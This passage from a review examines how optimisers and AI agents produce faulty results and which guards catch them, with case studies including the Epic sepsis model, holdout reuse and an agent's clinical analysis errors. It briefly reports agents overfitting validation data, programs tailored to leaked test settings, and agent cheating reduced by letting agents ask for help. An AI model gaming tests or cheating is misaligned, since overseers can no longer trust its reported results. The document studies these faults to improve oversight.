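Suppose earlier studies put a drug's volume of distribution at 12 litres, with a standard deviation of 4, and the new samples fit best at 36 litres. A modeller could forbid volumes above 20 litres or use the earlier studies as a prior. If the new estimate has a standard error of *s* and the errors are normally distributed, the prior gives

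*V* = (12/4² + 36/*s*²) / (1/4² + 1/*s*²)

| Standard error of the new estimate | Result with the hard limit | Result with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 20 litres | 24 litres |
| 40 litres | 20 litres | 12.2 litres |

The hard limit returns 20 litres in both cases, although the samples strongly support a larger volume in one and provide almost no information about the volume in the other. With the prior, the estimate is determined mainly by the data when they are precise, and by the prior when they are not.

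A hard limit is better for a rule without exceptions, such as one that forbids negative concentrations. It works best when the optimiser has information about how to get back within the limit, which Nelder–Mead lacked in the cancer simulation.

A penalty suits faults that vary in degree, such as an imprecise estimate, but someone has to choose its size. Richardson and colleagues used a penalty small enough for a good fit to outweigh it. Huang and colleagues' penalty of 10,000 points was almost a ban.

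A prior is a penalty whose size comes from earlier measurements. In a drug model it would add ((*V* − 12)/4)² points to the OFV, so an estimate of 36 litres would add 36 points. A prior is therefore the best choice when others have measured the same quantity well and the new data are sparse.

This advice is based on how the three forms work, not on a direct comparison. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues came closest to comparing them directly, but they changed both the optimiser and the form of the rule. With any of the three forms, a modeller can refit the data without the bound to see how much of the result comes from it.

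### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can expose a failure, but someone then has to reject or rebuild the result. This happened slowly with one widely used hospital model.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

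The company reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had already adopted. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of only 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis.

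University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had acted, since a later alert is of little use. The model caught 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7 percent of those with sepsis.

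This was an omission in the objective, and more data with the same definition would not have revealed it. The Michigan test revealed it by using a different definition.

One validation doesn't show how well a model will work at other hospitals. Independent tests of the Epic sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

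Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For the second row of the table, they set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

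| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The second version did better at every site. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original, while 95 used the new one.

Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local training at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. Part of the old problem also remains in the new test. Its definition of sepsis counts only patients who eventually received antibiotics and a culture test for infection, so a case that no doctor recognised would be counted as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

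### When a test set stops being external

Test data can lose their independence through repeated use, as the validation set did in ByteDance's chemistry search.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how using held-out data to choose attributes can inflate a classifier's score on that data. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled the cases at random, so no classifier could exceed 50 percent accuracy on new data. They split the cases into a training half and a held-out half. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction, and above a small threshold, in both halves. The analyst then combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier, which scored 63 percent on the held-out half.

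A rough calculation explains the 63 percent. The threshold was one standard deviation of a chance correlation, so about 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes would pass in both halves by luck. On the held-out half, each of these leans towards the right label by about 0.015 standard deviations. Summed over 500 attributes, the leanings total about 7.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of about √500, or 22, so the sum gives the right label about 63 percent of the time.

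Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the *reusable holdout*, places a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The program can give only a limited number of these noisy answers, and it stops answering questions once it reaches the limit.

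With this program, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the random data. On a second dataset with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. The reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 percentage points, because the program ignores differences smaller than its threshold. The experiment also used a smaller threshold than the mathematical guarantee requires.

Sun and colleagues give their search even less information, only which candidate the program accepted, if any. The allowance for error on each candidate also shrinks quickly. With an overall risk of 5 percent and eight candidates per round, it is 1 in 640 in the first round and about 4 in 10 quadrillion by round 100, after three acceptances. It has to be that small because a late candidate could depend on the test data through any of the possible sequences of earlier acceptances.

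This protection reduced final performance by almost nothing and made the record of progress more trustworthy. With 2,000 test examples, the reported final improvement was 0.43 percentage points too high for a search that simply kept the best score, compared with 0.05 for the protected search.

Test data can also leak through a task's description. The instructions for three of Gallego's tasks mentioned the held-out setting by mistake, and four winning programs contained code written specifically for it. When Gallego removed the mention and repeated the searches, no program had such code. In one pair of searches, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.3 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting when the instructions mentioned it, and 0.68 times as fast when they didn't.

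Bertran and colleagues found a way to detect overfitting without fresh data. They gave a second agent the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy, limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and asked it to rebuild the model. A summary that short can usually hold a sound strategy but not the chance patterns of a validation set. They therefore flagged a model as overfitted if the rebuilt version failed to match its validation score. This test caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. These agents were told to maximise the validation score, so subtler overfitting may be harder to detect.

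### What expert code review found

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues examined which errors in clinical data analysis take an expert to find. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

The agent completed 27 independent runs, nine for each of three tasks: proposing research questions, planning and carrying out an analysis from its aims alone, and carrying out an analysis from a detailed plan. A researcher with six years' experience compared the results with the published ones and read the code wherever they differed. The person who did the original analysis confirmed these checks.

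| Stage | Runs assessed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 9 | 18 questions, 3 of them hard to answer with the available data |
| Analysis plan | 9 | All chose the right statistical framework |
| Selecting eyes, from the aims alone | 9 | 7 selected 184 too few |
| Selecting eyes, from a detailed plan | 8 | 1 selected the wrong number |
| Statistical model, from a detailed plan | 8 | All included a variable that the plan excluded, and 4 got a main result 12 to 15 percent too low |
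| Written interpretation | 17 | 8 satisfactory, 7 with minor issues, 2 with clinically meaningful errors |

Many of these errors produced no warning when the code ran. The 184 eyes were missing because the agent had used the wrong inequality, such as "more than" instead of "at least". Finding the extra variable required reading the model's formula, because the agent's code could be wrong even when its plan was right.

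One run cut the patients' histories into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. This raised the concordance, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader who saw only the score would have preferred the faulty analysis. The same run also reversed another result, reporting that patients who started with better sight kept good sight for a shorter time. A clinician could notice that this was odd, but someone would have to check the code to find the cause.

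Repeating the analysis was a poor check because runs in the same mode often made the same mistake. Disagreement between PKGPT's three runs was a useful warning, but agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that a result is right.

Specific instructions helped with one problem. None of the original runs tested the assumptions of its statistical model. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such tests, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

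The study did not compare reviewed and unreviewed analyses. Its reviewers had the published answers, so they probably found more than they would have without a reference analysis. Wu and colleagues found that the published analysis itself violated an assumption of its method and did not account for some measurements coming from the same patient.

### Automation bias and joint performance

People may also defer to a machine's answer when they should reject it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In the 2023 experiment *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced,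 the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

Someone who reviews an optimised result is in a similar position and usually sees a good score as well. The Toronto radiotherapy studies reduced this problem by not telling doctors which plans a machine had made, but an ordinary review of a single plan lacks that protection.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

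In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and an AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and an AI 73 percent, but together they were right only 69 percent of the time.

A hospital therefore can't assume that a reviewer will improve a strong optimiser's average result. Reviewers may still be worth having, because the average may not reflect how serious individual errors are. If a doctor stops one plan that would injure the spinal cord, that benefit may outweigh the harm from many unnecessary changes. Testing this would require a trial that counts severe errors separately.

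### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer costs less than a specialist and can check every result. It can be useful when the fault is well defined. For example, GPT-5 with an optimised prompt did about as well as doctors at finding errors inserted into medical notes. Judging whether a piece of research is worth doing is harder.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared how language models and experienced researchers judged proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Guessing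 would give 50 percent, and for nearly all the models the difference from that figure could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The experts' labels are also opinions, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

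Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. Baig and colleagues estimated their agreement at 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent afterwards, but the second figure counts only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of discussion from that of confidence. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, so two reviewers who discuss a result may catch errors that one would miss.

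The wording of a prompt can change how strict an AI reviewer is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgements of research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4 percent of the unsound proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With an aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A team that uses such a reviewer needs to measure both kinds of error on cases with known answers.

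### Guards and faults

Researchers could test human review by planting known faults in optimised results and comparing which faults reach use with and without a reviewer. In the table, "no control" means that none of the studies of optimisers and agents provides controlled evidence for that combination, not that the guard fails.

| Guard | Stuck search | Overfitting | Omission | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
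| Domain bounds | No control | Helped with simulated drug data; a chemistry search with rules still overfitted | Helped against faults that the rules covered | No control |
| Limited feedback or access | No control | Helped | No control | Helped |
| Ensembles and penalties on distance | No control | Helped with learned rewards | Helped in simulations, but shared errors remained | No control |
| External validation | No control | No control, though it exposed the fault in chemistry | No control, though it exposed the fault in the sepsis model | No control |
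| Human review | No control | No control | No control | No control for review itself; the option to ask for help reduced cheating |
| AI review | No control | No control | Helped in planning ultrasound surgery | No control |
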